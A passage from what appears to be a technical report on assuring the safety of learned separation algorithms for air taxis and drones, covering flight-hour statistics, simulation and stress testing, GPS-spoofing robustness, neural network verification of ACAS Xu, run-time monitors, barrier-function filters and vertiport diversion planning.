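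SkyGrid also swapped the tactical planner's resolver, the part that chooses manoeuvres, without changing anything else. A learned resolver and a rule-based one produced the same safety outcome, but the learned one issued 16.7% (one in six) fewer instructions. The converging aircraft needed only four instructions in total, so the saving may be a single speed change. SkyGrid says the rule-based resolver is easier to certify.

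The checker may approve a manoeuvre that causes a conflict if its forecast has the wrong wind or the wrong position for a nearby aircraft. It also has to test the manoeuvres of neighbouring aircraft together, in case they conflict with each other. This requires either a central system or aircraft that share their plans. If the checker rejects a proposal with only seconds left to act, a run-time safeguard has to supply another manoeuvre.

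A learned algorithm can also play a smaller role by adjusting the settings of a conventional one. The Austrian review describes how Ribeiro and colleagues trained a neural network to tune the same kind of geometric method that Vlaskin and colleagues used as their baseline. Engineers can inspect the formula that produces the final manoeuvre, but they still have to make sure it is safe at every setting the neural network might choose. For a first corridor network with light traffic, saving one instruction in six is a poor reason to accept a resolver that is harder to certify. The learned version would have to show a benefit in traffic dense enough for the rules to fail, and SkyGrid's published cases do not include such traffic.

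## Testing and verifying a learned algorithm

Even if a learned resolver outperformed the rules in dense traffic, its developers would still need evidence of how it behaves in situations it has not encountered. They can count its failures, search for new ones, test it with bad data or unfamiliar traffic, and prove mathematical statements about its neural network.

### Counting flight hours

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of *p* per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* hours is about e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5% when *pN* = 3. After *N* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

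*p* = 3/*N*.

The limit for a catastrophic equipment failure is one in a billion per hour, and showing that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 air taxis, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Showing that the system meets ICAO's collision target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ would take the same fleet 200 years. A single failure in *N* hours raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, so either test would take more than 50% longer.

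*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet transports fly more than 75 million hours a year and have about one mid-air collision every 650 million hours. At 75 million hours a year, even the world's airlines would need 40 years to log 3 billion hours. Airlines built up their safety record in service, but an air taxi developer needs to know whether its system is safe before dense service begins.

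Counting near mid-air collisions instead would shorten the wait. Katz and colleagues put the chance that one ends in a collision below 10%. A rate of one near mid-air collision in 100 million hours would then imply fewer than one collision in a billion hours, and the fleet could demonstrate that rate in 100 years instead of 1,000. However, the 10% figure comes from conventional aircraft and might not hold for air taxis following each other along the same track at the same height.

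The flight hours are also evidence only about the version of the software that flew them. Retraining a network produces a new policy, so engineers must either argue that the old hours still count or start again.

### Simulated encounters

A simulator can supply the flight hours needed for testing, since it runs much faster than real time and its crashes harm no one. The results depend on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones, so analysts use an encounter model, which describes statistically how aircraft move near each other.

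The main US models are based on encounters found in nine months of radar tracks covering much of the country. They use two linked sets of probabilities fitted to those encounters. The first describes the starting situation, including the aircraft's heights, speeds and distance apart, and preserves connections between these values, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The second describes how each aircraft's motion is likely to change from one moment to the next. To create a new encounter, the computer draws a starting situation from the first set and uses the second to move both aircraft forward in time.

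Nobody has radar tracks of dense air taxi traffic. An encounter model for urban air mobility exists, but Katz and colleagues say that modellers have to rely on expert knowledge where a new type of aircraft has produced too little data. Modellers can sample the paths of two visual flights independently because no controller coordinates them. In a corridor where every aircraft uses the same learned policy, however, each aircraft's movements depend on the others', so the policy being tested partly determines which encounters occur.

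More simulation runs make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct errors in the model. Suppose the model leaves out a situation that arises once in 10 million flight hours and ends in a collision one time in ten. That situation alone would cause one collision per 100 million flight hours, twice ICAO's allowance, and no number of runs with that model would reveal it.

Flight tests are mainly useful for checking the simulator. The team developing ACAS Xa for airliners flew 279 scripted encounters. By the 3/*N* rule, 279 successes would show only that the failure rate was below about 1%. But the team could compare the recordings with its simulations, correct the simulations where they differed, and fix several performance problems. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations led to further changes to the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

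### Searching for failures

If near mid-air collisions occur in one encounter in a billion, a random simulation needs billions of encounters to measure the rate. Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. Each failure counts with a weight

*w* = real probability of the run / its probability in the simulation.

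Suppose an aircraft responds late in 1 encounter in 10,000. The simulator makes it respond late in half of its runs, so each late run gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 10,000 runs produce 100 near mid-air collisions, all with late responses, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or 2 in a million. An ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce 100 near mid-air collisions.

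The tester has to guess which conditions are dangerous. The cross-entropy method improves the guess by shifting each round of simulation towards the conditions that caused failures in the last one. If some kind of failure doesn't appear in the early rounds, the method may shift away from the conditions that cause it and underestimate the probability of failure.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A second learning program controls the chance events in the simulator, such as sensor noise, pilot delays and the other aircraft's turns. For collision-avoidance software, it does so by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020). The program learns to maximize its score, which is the sum of the logarithms of the events' probabilities. A run that ends without a near mid-air collision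 gets the worst possible score. A failure that requires two independent events with chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 therefore scores worse than one that requires a single 1-in-10,000 event.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how members of the ACAS X validation team used the method on prototypes of the system. They searched encounters involving two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions, compared ACAS X with the older TCAS, and passed the results to the developers. Engineers could use a similar comparison after retraining a learned policy, to look for cases where the new version fails and the old one did not. But a search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate.

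Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, measured how much random simulation can miss. They studied the small neural networks that researchers had trained to imitate an early ACAS Xu table. Their simulation used perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, with speeds and angles drawn evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two cases:

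| | Aircraft at the same height | Heights converging |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average near mid-air collisions per batch | 17 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any failure, random simulation | 268 knots | 203 knots |
| Fastest own aircraft in a failure, directed search | 522 knots | 571 knots |

If batches average 0.07 failures each, about 14 in 15 contain none. A tester who ran one of those 14 could correctly claim a failure rate below 2 in a million encounters, but would learn nothing about the remaining failures. Bak and Tran's directed search, which works backwards from collisions, usually found a failure in less than a minute.

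### Wrong positions

A policy that works with accurate data may fail when the data are wrong. Small drones get their positions from satellite navigation and broadcast them to their neighbours, so interference can corrupt all the position data a policy uses. Signals reflected off buildings cause position errors of 10 to 60 metres, according to Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals, has succeeded in 5% to 40% of field attempts.

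Zongo and colleagues simulated delivery drones on two 10-kilometre routes that cross and later merge. The policy controls only speed, in steps of 5 knots a second. Each second, with probability *R*, the simulator gives a drone a false observation, with errors of up to 60 metres in position, 2 metres a second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. It takes the direction of each error from the critic, the part of the network that predicts the return *V*. For a number *s* in the observation with a largest allowed error *κ*,

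false value = *s* − *κ* × sign(∂*V*/∂*s*).

This pushes every number in the direction that lowers the predicted return, and it takes only one calculation instead of a long search for the worst error.

The team first trained a policy on clean data. They then trained a copy further with false observations mixed in, and penalised it both for acting differently on clean and false data and for departing from the original policy on clean data. Without the second penalty, training became unstable and the copy had many near mid-air collisions even when its data were accurate.

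The team ran each policy 100 times at every level of corruption. The original had almost no near mid-air collisions, defined here as approaches within 100 metres, until *R* reached about 25%, and it had about 18 per run at 95%. The copy stayed near zero up to about 35% and had about 5 per run at 95%. Training on false data helped, but the team did not test whether choosing the errors this way works better than adding random noise.

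"Near zero" is also a weak result by aviation standards. If a run has about 65 drones, as in a later experiment in the same airspace, and each flies for a little over eight minutes, 100 runs contain about 900 flight hours. Even with no near mid-air collisions in those hours, the upper bound on the rate would be one per 300 flight hours.

The simulated errors also come and go at random, which makes them easier to handle than a real attack. At *R* = 35%, a drone gets accurate data in about two seconds out of three, and the chance of ten false observations in a row is about 1 in 36,000. A skilled spoofer first matches the real signal and then slowly moves the reported position away from the true one, so that every reading looks plausible and all the errors point the same way. Zongo and colleagues say their model doesn't cover such an attack, and they expect the benefit of their training to shrink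 as attacks become more persistent.

They also proved a limit on how much return the policy can lose:

loss ≤ *γR*/(1 − *γ*) × *Q* × √(2*B*),

where *γ* is the discount factor, *Q* is the largest possible size of the return and *B* measures how differently the policy acts on clean and false data. With their *γ* of 0.99 and *R* = 35%, a *B* of 0.01 gives a limit of 4.9*Q*. Two returns can never differ by more than 2*Q*, so the limit says nothing until *B* is below about 0.0017. Even then, it limits the loss of training score, which is only indirectly related to collisions.

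In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a policy trained on clean data against persistent errors. In their model, an attacker hides danger by making nearby aircraft seem farther away or moving apart. With accurate data, the policy had 0.02 near mid-air collisions per run, or two in 100 runs. Position errors of up to 15 metres, much smaller than the 100-metre minimum, raised the rate roughly tenfold to 0.19, and errors of up to 60 metres raised it to 0.67. These increases are imprecise because the baseline is only two events.

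The worst figure in this experiment is 0.67 per run, compared with about 18 for a similarly trained policy in the earlier one. Lowering the critic's predicted return generally makes the traffic look more dangerous than it is, so the drones in the earlier experiment may have been reacting to threats that weren't there. Their headings were also wrong, and the false picture kept appearing and disappearing. The two experiments don't show which of these differences mattered most. Saying that a policy tolerates 60-metre errors therefore means little without a description of how the errors behave.

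### Unfamiliar traffic

Developers also need to test the policy on traffic patterns that were not in its training. Aloor and colleagues' corridor policy and Aziz and Wei's transformer each did well on some new layouts and worse on others, so good results on one layout do not reliably predict results on another.

A stronger test would use whole kinds of situation that were left out of training, such as an abandoned landing or a closed vertiport. If the policy handles those, it has probably learned something general. If it fails in some of them, its developers can exclude those situations from service or train on them. If they train on them, they need new situations for the test.

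The policies controlling nearby aircraft can also change. Sharifi and colleagues found that the learned policies of two drone companies can reach an equilibrium in which each has adapted to the other. If one company then retrains its policy, the other's drones encounter behaviour they never trained with, even though their own software hasn't changed. When reporting results, testers would therefore have to specify every policy in the airspace, including those of competitors.

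### Proofs about a single decision

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every situation within stated limits. The ACAS Xu networks became the standard example for proofs about neural networks.

The 45 networks together take up about a thousandth of the space of the table they imitate. The system chooses one according to its previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and both speeds as inputs, and outputs a score for each of five instructions: do nothing, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right. It has six layers of 50 neurons, and each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

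With a fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which are easy to analyse. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published Reluplex, an algorithm that avoids trying most of them. It solves the linear equations while temporarily letting some neurons break the on-off rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when the repairs don't work.

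The Stanford team used Reluplex to prove common-sense properties of the networks, for example that they order a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took more than a day. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's winning tool typically settled an ACAS Xu question in less than three seconds and took 13 seconds on a harder one.

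Most leading tools now use a method called branch and bound. The tool calculates limits on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs. If the limits rule out a violation, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool splits the range, or treats one neuron's on and off cases separately, and tries again. One example is *x* − *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1. A program that treats the two terms separately calculates limits of −1 and 1. Splitting the range in half narrows the limits to −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits bring them as close to zero as needed. Graphics processors can work on thousands of these pieces in parallel.

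The tools often find a counterexample instead of a proof. A new set of 50 ACAS Xu questions tested monotonicity, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input changes, and the tools found violations in all 50. A violation isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may involve a tiny range of inputs or a harmless instruction. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) therefore calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. The calculation depends on how often each input occurs, which may not be known.

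Proof tools can be wrong. On a set of problems meant to expose unsound tools, the competition's overall winner gave one wrong answer and the fourth-placed tool gave eight. Running two independent tools would reduce this risk. Most tools also calculate with exact numbers, while the aircraft's computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to a limit may differ on board. Leaving a margin around each limit would make this less of a problem.

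Separation policies are larger than the ACAS Xu networks. The policy that Zongo and colleagues trained takes six numbers for its own drone and for each of up to five neighbours, which makes 36 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu. It also uses attention, which current verification tools can handle in some networks. However, the overall winner proved only 123 of 200 problems about image-recognition transformers.

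Engineers can also express only a limited range of properties, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists among the current challenges, along with scalability. Until this year, the competition's standard format could not describe a property involving two copies of the same network. Engineers would need that kind of property for two air taxis carrying the same policy.

### Proofs about a whole encounter

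Even a complete set of such properties does not necessarily show that aircraft stay apart. Each property describes a single decision, but the network makes another every second, from a position that its last instruction helped to create. Each turn may be sensible when it is chosen, but the aircraft can still collide if the network keeps reversing its instructions. A proof of separation therefore has to cover the aircraft's motion as well as the network's decisions, an approach researchers call closed-loop verification.

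Bak and Tran attempted this for the ACAS Xu networks. They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings, which turned an infinite range of situations into a finite list. They then divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they worked out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the collision. They repeated this until either no earlier positions remained, so the group was unreachable, or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, so they had found a complete path to a collision.

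Bak and Tran found many such paths, and replaying them with the original, unrounded networks confirmed near mid-air collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where its value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure. The results show that networks with many proven properties can still steer an aircraft into a collision, even when the sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight. They don't show that the ACAS Xu standard is unsafe, because these networks imitated an early prototype.

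The method can also prove safety within narrower limits. With the aircraft's own speed between 592 and 711 knots, faster than any air taxi flies, no group was reachable. The computer took 32 minutes to check 3.7 million cases. A second proof, which took about a minute, fixed one aircraft at 118 knots and the other at 110, closer to air taxi speeds. Both proofs apply only to the rounded version of the system and check for collisions once a second. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots get about 2,000 feet nearer in that time, so they could pass through the 500-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. A developer could also install the rounded version so that the proof applied to the system that flies, though its manoeuvres would be slightly coarser.

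*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects the two kinds of proof. It begins with a set of permitted manoeuvres and a mathematical proof that any controller keeping to them stays safe indefinitely. From this it derives a condition that each decision must meet, and uses a network-verification tool to check that the network always meets it. A network property derived from such a proof does establish separation. The paper applies the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance and proves safety without a time limit in some scenarios. In others, it maps all the situations in which the network breaks the condition. Most other closed-loop methods cover only a fixed period, often seconds, whereas a corridor flight lasts several minutes.

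Both results cover two aircraft, and no published proof appears to cover three or more that all fly a learned separation policy. The number of situations to check grows very quickly as aircraft are added. Describing two aircraft at the same height takes five variables: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speed. A third aircraft adds four more. With 20 values for each variable, the number of situations rises from 3.2 million to 512 billion. Checking them all at the speed of Bak and Tran's 32-minute proof would take more than eight years, and a fourth aircraft would multiply that time by 160,000.

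Newer methods avoid listing every situation, but they are still far from being able to verify a busy merge. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, treat several time steps of the network and the vehicle's motion as one calculation and apply branch and bound to all of it. They report significant improvements but call scalability "the central obstacle", because existing tools cannot handle the networks and motion of realistic autonomous systems. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests its method on a cart, a simplified car and the attitude of one aircraft. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proposes a method for several agents whose networks have memory, and notes that many earlier methods handle only one agent or a limited period.

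Proofs for larger groups are possible when they don't depend on the network. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, prove that aircraft flying in formation behind a leader won't collide, because each follower always has a known safe manoeuvre along the leader's path. All 100 simulated trials were free of collisions, but the proof is much stronger evidence, because the trials alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. The proof doesn't cover air taxis from competing companies that merge from different directions, because they have no common leader.

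### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and supports each of those with evidence. For a corridor, the main claim might be that collisions will stay below ICAO's target with a named policy, on named routes, up to a stated level of traffic. The argument could look like this:

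| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Planning leaves few enough conflicts | Traffic simulations, early operations | Disruption that delays many flights at once |
| The policy resolves nearly all of them | Random simulation and importance sampling | Whether simulated conflicts resemble real ones |
| Developers have found the likeliest failures | Stress testing, unfamiliar layouts | A search can miss a kind of failure |
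| The policy tolerates bad data | Tests with false positions | Errors that persist or affect everyone |
| The network never breaks certain rules | Proof | Covers one decision or two aircraft |
| The aircraft carries the policy that passed | Software records, tests on the flight computer | Retraining, rounding differences |

The methods in the table complement each other. For example, stress testing can identify which conditions to exaggerate in importance sampling, and a proof can remove some situations from the simulation. Regulators may also value a proof more than better measured performance. Zongo and Wei found that checking a policy's manoeuvres against a mathematical safety condition barely reduced near mid-air collisions, while correcting its inputs reduced them by 90%. They add that the first method might still be preferable for a safety case because its guarantee doesn't depend on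 the policy. That guarantee is useful only if meeting the condition keeps aircraft apart.

There is no agreed way to weigh such evidence yet. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, concludes that assurance frameworks must improve significantly before aviation can safely use machine learning in critical systems.

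Today's policies would fail on the second row because they leave far too many conflicts unresolved. With a much better policy, the hardest step would be showing that the simulated conflicts are realistic. In the earlier illustration with 0.1 conflicts per flight hour, the policy could fail to resolve at most 1 conflict in 20 million. By the 3/*N* rule, resolving all of 60 million simulated conflicts would support that limit. If each simulation took a tenth of a second, 100 processors could run them all in 17 hours.

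The simulated conflicts must include the rare, difficult ones about as often as they occur in the real corridor. If the difficult ones are three times as common there as in the simulation, the policy will miss three times as many. Checking directly for a situation that arises once in 20 million conflicts would require about 60 million real conflicts, or 600 million flight hours. That would take 200 years, as long as counting collisions would.

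Analysts can avoid part of this wait by breaking a rare situation into more common events. If a large position error, a late message and an abandoned landing each occur in 1 conflict in 300, and they are independent, all three coincide in 1 conflict in 27 million. Analysts could measure how often each event occurs from a few thousand conflicts in early operations with wide spacing. Independence is much harder to establish, because a single jammed satellite signal could delay aircraft, corrupt their positions and send several of them around for another landing at the same time.

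## Safeguards for when the algorithm, its data or a vertiport fails

No test programme can cover every such coincidence, so designers also prepare for failures in flight. They can add verified software that overrules a learned policy when necessary, and they can plan what fifty aircraft should do if a vertiport closes or a ground computer stops. A published standard covers the software safeguard, but the plans are still mostly lists of work to do.

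### A monitor, a backup and a switch

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use an unverified controller, as long as verified software monitors it and can take over in time. The current standard is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which replaced a 2017 edition. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems, which could include the central computer SkyGrid proposes for Class X.

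With a learned separation policy, the steps would be:

1. The policy proposes a manoeuvre.
2. An input manager discards impossible data and checks whether measurements from different sensors agree.
3. A safety monitor uses the checked data to predict whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
4. If it is, a switch disconnects the policy and connects a recovery function, a backup that engineers have verified.
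5. When the policy's commands become acceptable again, the monitor may hand control back.

ASTM gives the example of the ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the unverified part. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The designer has to decide how early the monitor should step in. Suppose an air taxi is closing on the one ahead at speed *c*. The monitor and switch take time *t* to act, and the aircraft then slows at rate *a*. Before it stops closing, it gets nearer by

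*ct* + *c*²/(2*a*).

With *c* = 10 metres a second, *t* = 3 seconds and *a* = 1 metre per second squared, that is 30 + 50 = 80 metres. If the minimum distance is 500 metres, the monitor has to act at 580 metres or more. Acting much earlier causes needless takeovers, so ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate. They should also prevent "chattering", in which control keeps switching back and forth. The monitor could, for instance, hand control back only when the gap reaches 650 metres.

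The standard also lets designers upgrade the unverified part after certification with few changes to the approval. This matters for learned policies, because retraining otherwise makes earlier test hours much less useful. However, ASTM warns that run-time assurance does not replace good design of the unverified part.

### Control barrier functions

A switch replaces the policy's command entirely. A filter based on a control barrier function can instead change the command only as much as safety requires. The designer defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the aircraft are safe and zero at the limit. At every step, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

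*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*(now),

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The aircraft may use up at most a fraction *γ* of the remaining margin in each step, so a margin that starts positive can shrink but never falls below zero.

Take two air taxis on the same track with a minimum distance of 500 metres. The leader flies at 50 metres a second (97 knots), and the follower is 700 metres behind at 60 metres a second. The margin is the gap minus 500 metres, or 200 metres, and *γ* is 0.05 per second. The policy now commands 62 metres a second. In one second, the gap would shrink to 688 metres and the margin to 188, but the rule requires at least 190. The filter therefore reduces the command to 60. If the policy keeps asking for more speed, the filter slows the follower gradually:

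| Time | Gap | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 700 m | 60.0 m/s |
| 1 second | 690 m | 59.5 m/s |
| 10 seconds | 620 m | 56.0 m/s |
| 30 seconds | 543 m | 52.1 m/s |
| 60 seconds | 509 m | 50.5 m/s |

The guarantee holds only if the aircraft can carry out the commands. With *γ* = 0.15, the filter would at first have allowed the follower to fly at 80 metres a second, closing on the aircraft ahead at 30 metres a second. An air taxi that slows at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to lose that closing speed, but the follower has only 200 metres.

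That braking limit comes from the air taxi model that Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) use in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. They build such limits into the margin by calculating, for each combination of relative position, heading and speeds, how far apart two aircraft can stay if both take the best evasive action. They do this calculation before any flight, and it takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

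### Filtering a learned policy when positions are wrong

In July 2026, Zongo and Wei tested two filters on their learned policy for delivery drones, using the position errors described earlier, which hide danger. They ran each setting 100 times with about 65 drones.

Both filters first work out the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the data, given a largest likely error that the designer sets in advance. At the setting that worked best, they treated two drones as up to 84 metres closer together than reported.

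The action filter uses the pessimistic picture to check the policy's three possible commands (slow down, hold speed or speed up) against a barrier condition, then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's choice. The observation filter gives the policy the pessimistic picture as input and carries out whatever command the policy returns.

| Largest position error | Near mid-air collisions per run, no filter | With observation filter |
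|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The observation filter cut near mid-air collisions by about 90% on average and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. The action filter made no measurable difference.

Zongo and Wei blame the action filter's failure on its condition for safe commands, which covers only the next second and can interrupt a sequence of speed changes that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. The filter almost always found a command that met this condition, so a shortage of safe commands doesn't explain the failure. The filter also assumes that the neighbouring drone will hold its speed for that second, although the neighbour's own policy may be changing it. When Zongo and Wei gave closing speed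 a very large weight in the condition, the filtered drones did worse than unfiltered ones.

At the most cautious setting, when the position data were nearly accurate, the action filter overrode the policy in up to 100% of decisions without making the drones safer. The observation filter never overrides the policy, so excess caution would instead make the drones slow down unnecessarily. Zongo and Wei expect longer flights and less traffic capacity, but measured neither.

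The observation filter may reduce safety when the data is accurate. There were eight near mid-air collisions in 100 runs with the filter and two in 100 runs without it. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the increase is uncertain. If the increase is real, the filter adds 0.06 near mid-air collisions to a run with accurate data and prevents 0.30 in a run with 30-metre errors. Leaving it on permanently would then reduce collisions overall only if more than about one run in six had errors of that size. Switching it on when navigation deteriorates would be better, but a skilled attacker would try to keep the aircraft from detecting the deterioration.

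The filter also assumes that headings are correct and that errors stay within the designer's limit. An attacker who could falsify headings could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing. Because the unverified policy still makes the final decision, observation filtering alone doesn't provide the assurance that ASTM describes, but it could improve the policy's performance in a system that also has a verified backup.

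### When neighbours need opposite responses

Both the speed example and the margins that Choi and colleagues calculate deal with one pair of aircraft at a time. An air taxi in a busy corridor has neighbours ahead and behind, and the rules for the two can contradict each other. Suppose the gap on each side is 600 metres, so both margins are 100 metres. With *γ* = 0.05, the aircraft may close on each neighbour by at most 5 metres a second. If the leader slows to 40 metres a second and the aircraft behind continues at 55, the middle aircraft must fly

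- no faster than 45 metres a second, to protect the gap ahead;
- no slower than 50 metres a second, to protect the gap behind.

No speed satisfies both rules. Slowing the aircraft behind could start a chain of secondary conflicts.

Turning can lead to a similar trap. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that started at safe distances from one another. Any two could have avoided a collision, but all three together could not keep the minimum distance, even though they were all trying to. Researchers call such a position a "leaky corner". Finding every leaky corner in advance requires too much computation, for the same reason that proofs for three or more aircraft do.

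Choi and colleagues therefore use three layers. The first is a training penalty for approaching other aircraft when more than one is within a "conflict range", which teaches the policy to avoid crowded encounters. In flight, the second layer identifies the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger. The third is a filter that changes both aircraft's commands only as much as needed to keep that pair safe.

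The design was tested on air taxi routes around San Francisco Bay, with a minimum separation of 1,500 feet and 25 runs for each policy. The table compares the design with a policy trained with the filter but no penalty, and with one trained with neither.

| | Filter and penalty | Filter only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight aircraft merging: average flight time | 451 s | 618 s | 676 s |
| Same: moments below minimum separation | 0.021% | 0.042% | 0.055% |
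| Sixteen aircraft on crossing corridors: average flight time | 661 s | 781 s | 987 s |
| Same: moments below minimum separation | 0.056% | 0.129% | 0.058% |

Training with safety in mind made flights much faster, which is encouraging because safeguards often slow traffic. The safety benefit was less consistent. At the crossing, the full design was hardly safer than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, and training with the filter alone more than doubled the breaches. A share of 0.056% is about two seconds per hour below the minimum distance.

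The conflict range is also large compared with the spacing operators want. It is 4,600 feet for a minimum separation of 2,200 feet, so aircraft following each other at half a nautical mile, or about 3,040 feet, would always have at least two neighbours inside it. Keeping them more than 4,600 feet apart would limit a track at 120 knots to about 158 aircraft an hour, compared with 240 at half-mile spacing. The range is deliberately cautious because it allows for the worst thing a neighbour could do. It could be smaller for aircraft that all fly in the same direction.

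Aloor and colleagues suggest this kind of filter as the tactical layer behind their corridor policy, but the filter's proof covers only pairs of aircraft at a single height. Choi and colleagues also flew three small drones with the system, using positions from motion capture in the laboratory instead of onboard sensors.

### Bad data, shared airspace and nowhere to stop

A filter can only be as accurate as the positions it receives. In the speed example, suppose false satellite signals make each aircraft appear 60 metres farther from the other than it is. The reported gap is 700 metres but the true gap is 580, so the true margin is 80 metres. The filter allows the follower to close at 10 metres a second when the correct limit is 4, and it eventually lets the aircraft come within 380 metres of each other while the reported gap is 500. A monitor that takes its positions from the same signals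 wouldn't detect the error. This is a shared fault of the kind that dominated the earlier safety calculation. ASTM's input manager can catch it only if it has an independent measurement to compare with the false signals.

The backup must also be extremely reliable. Suppose the learned policy left 1 conflict in 20 unresolved, in line with Brittain and colleagues' risk ratio. To meet the earlier illustrative limit of 1 missed conflict in 20 million, the monitor and backup together could miss only 1 in a million of those unresolved conflicts. A backup that good would almost be an adequate separator by itself. In that design, the learned policy would mainly improve traffic flow, and the verified part would provide nearly all of the safety.

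A backup that works for one aircraft may not work for fifty. A single air taxi with a fault can reasonably turn right out of the corridor, but if a bad data feed triggers the same response in every aircraft, they may all turn into the next route. The F-16 system has an easier task because it avoids the ground, which doesn't move. ASTM wrote its standard for a single run-time assurance system, and the standard covers several only if their outputs are independent. Each air taxi would control only its own movements, but the safety of its backup would depend on what the others do.

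The standard also assures safe behaviour only where engineers have verified that the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can correct it. *AI/ML Assurance*, a NASA presentation by Brat, Ellis and Brandt, likewise calls for the safety argument to cover the mission, the environment, the failover plans and the monitors. For a corridor, that argument would have to include the number of aircraft and what their backups do.

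An air taxi flying on its wings has to keep moving, so its backup system can't brake to a stop as a car's often can. The air taxi that Choi and colleagues modelled can't fly slower than 60 knots in that mode. At its normal speed of 110 knots, its tightest circle would take about a minute and be about 1.1 kilometres across. Even at minimum speed, the circle would fill the 600-metre width of the corridors that Aloor and Balakrishnan simulated. Many eVTOLs can hover, but hovering drains the battery quickly, so every backup plan needs a place to land.

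### A vertiport closes

A blocked pad, a fire or a sudden storm can close a vertiport while flights are on their way. The vertiport operator or aircraft that can't land would alert the ground system. SkyGrid says the system could then hold departures, assign airborne flights to other landing sites and send operators new flight plans. Boeing wants the response to follow a plan agreed in advance, including with air traffic control, and proposes "playbooks" that allow for uncertainty about position, timing and energy.

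Energy limits these plans more than anything else. According to SkyGrid and Eve Air Mobility's *Closing the Gap*, electric air taxis will be able to fly and wait for much less time than conventional aircraft, so any delay should happen on the ground. That is good advice for ordinary congestion, but it doesn't help aircraft already in the air when a vertiport closes.

Suppose *n* aircraft have to divert together to a site that is *d* minutes away and can accept one extra arrival every *i* minutes. The last one lands after

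*d* + (*n* − 1)*i* minutes.

If six air taxis divert to a site five minutes away that can take one extra arrival every five minutes, the last lands after 30 minutes. US rules require a helicopter flying visually to carry enough fuel for 20 minutes beyond its destination. If the air taxis had the same reserve, four would land in time and two would need another site. To take all six within 20 minutes, the site would have to accept one every three minutes.

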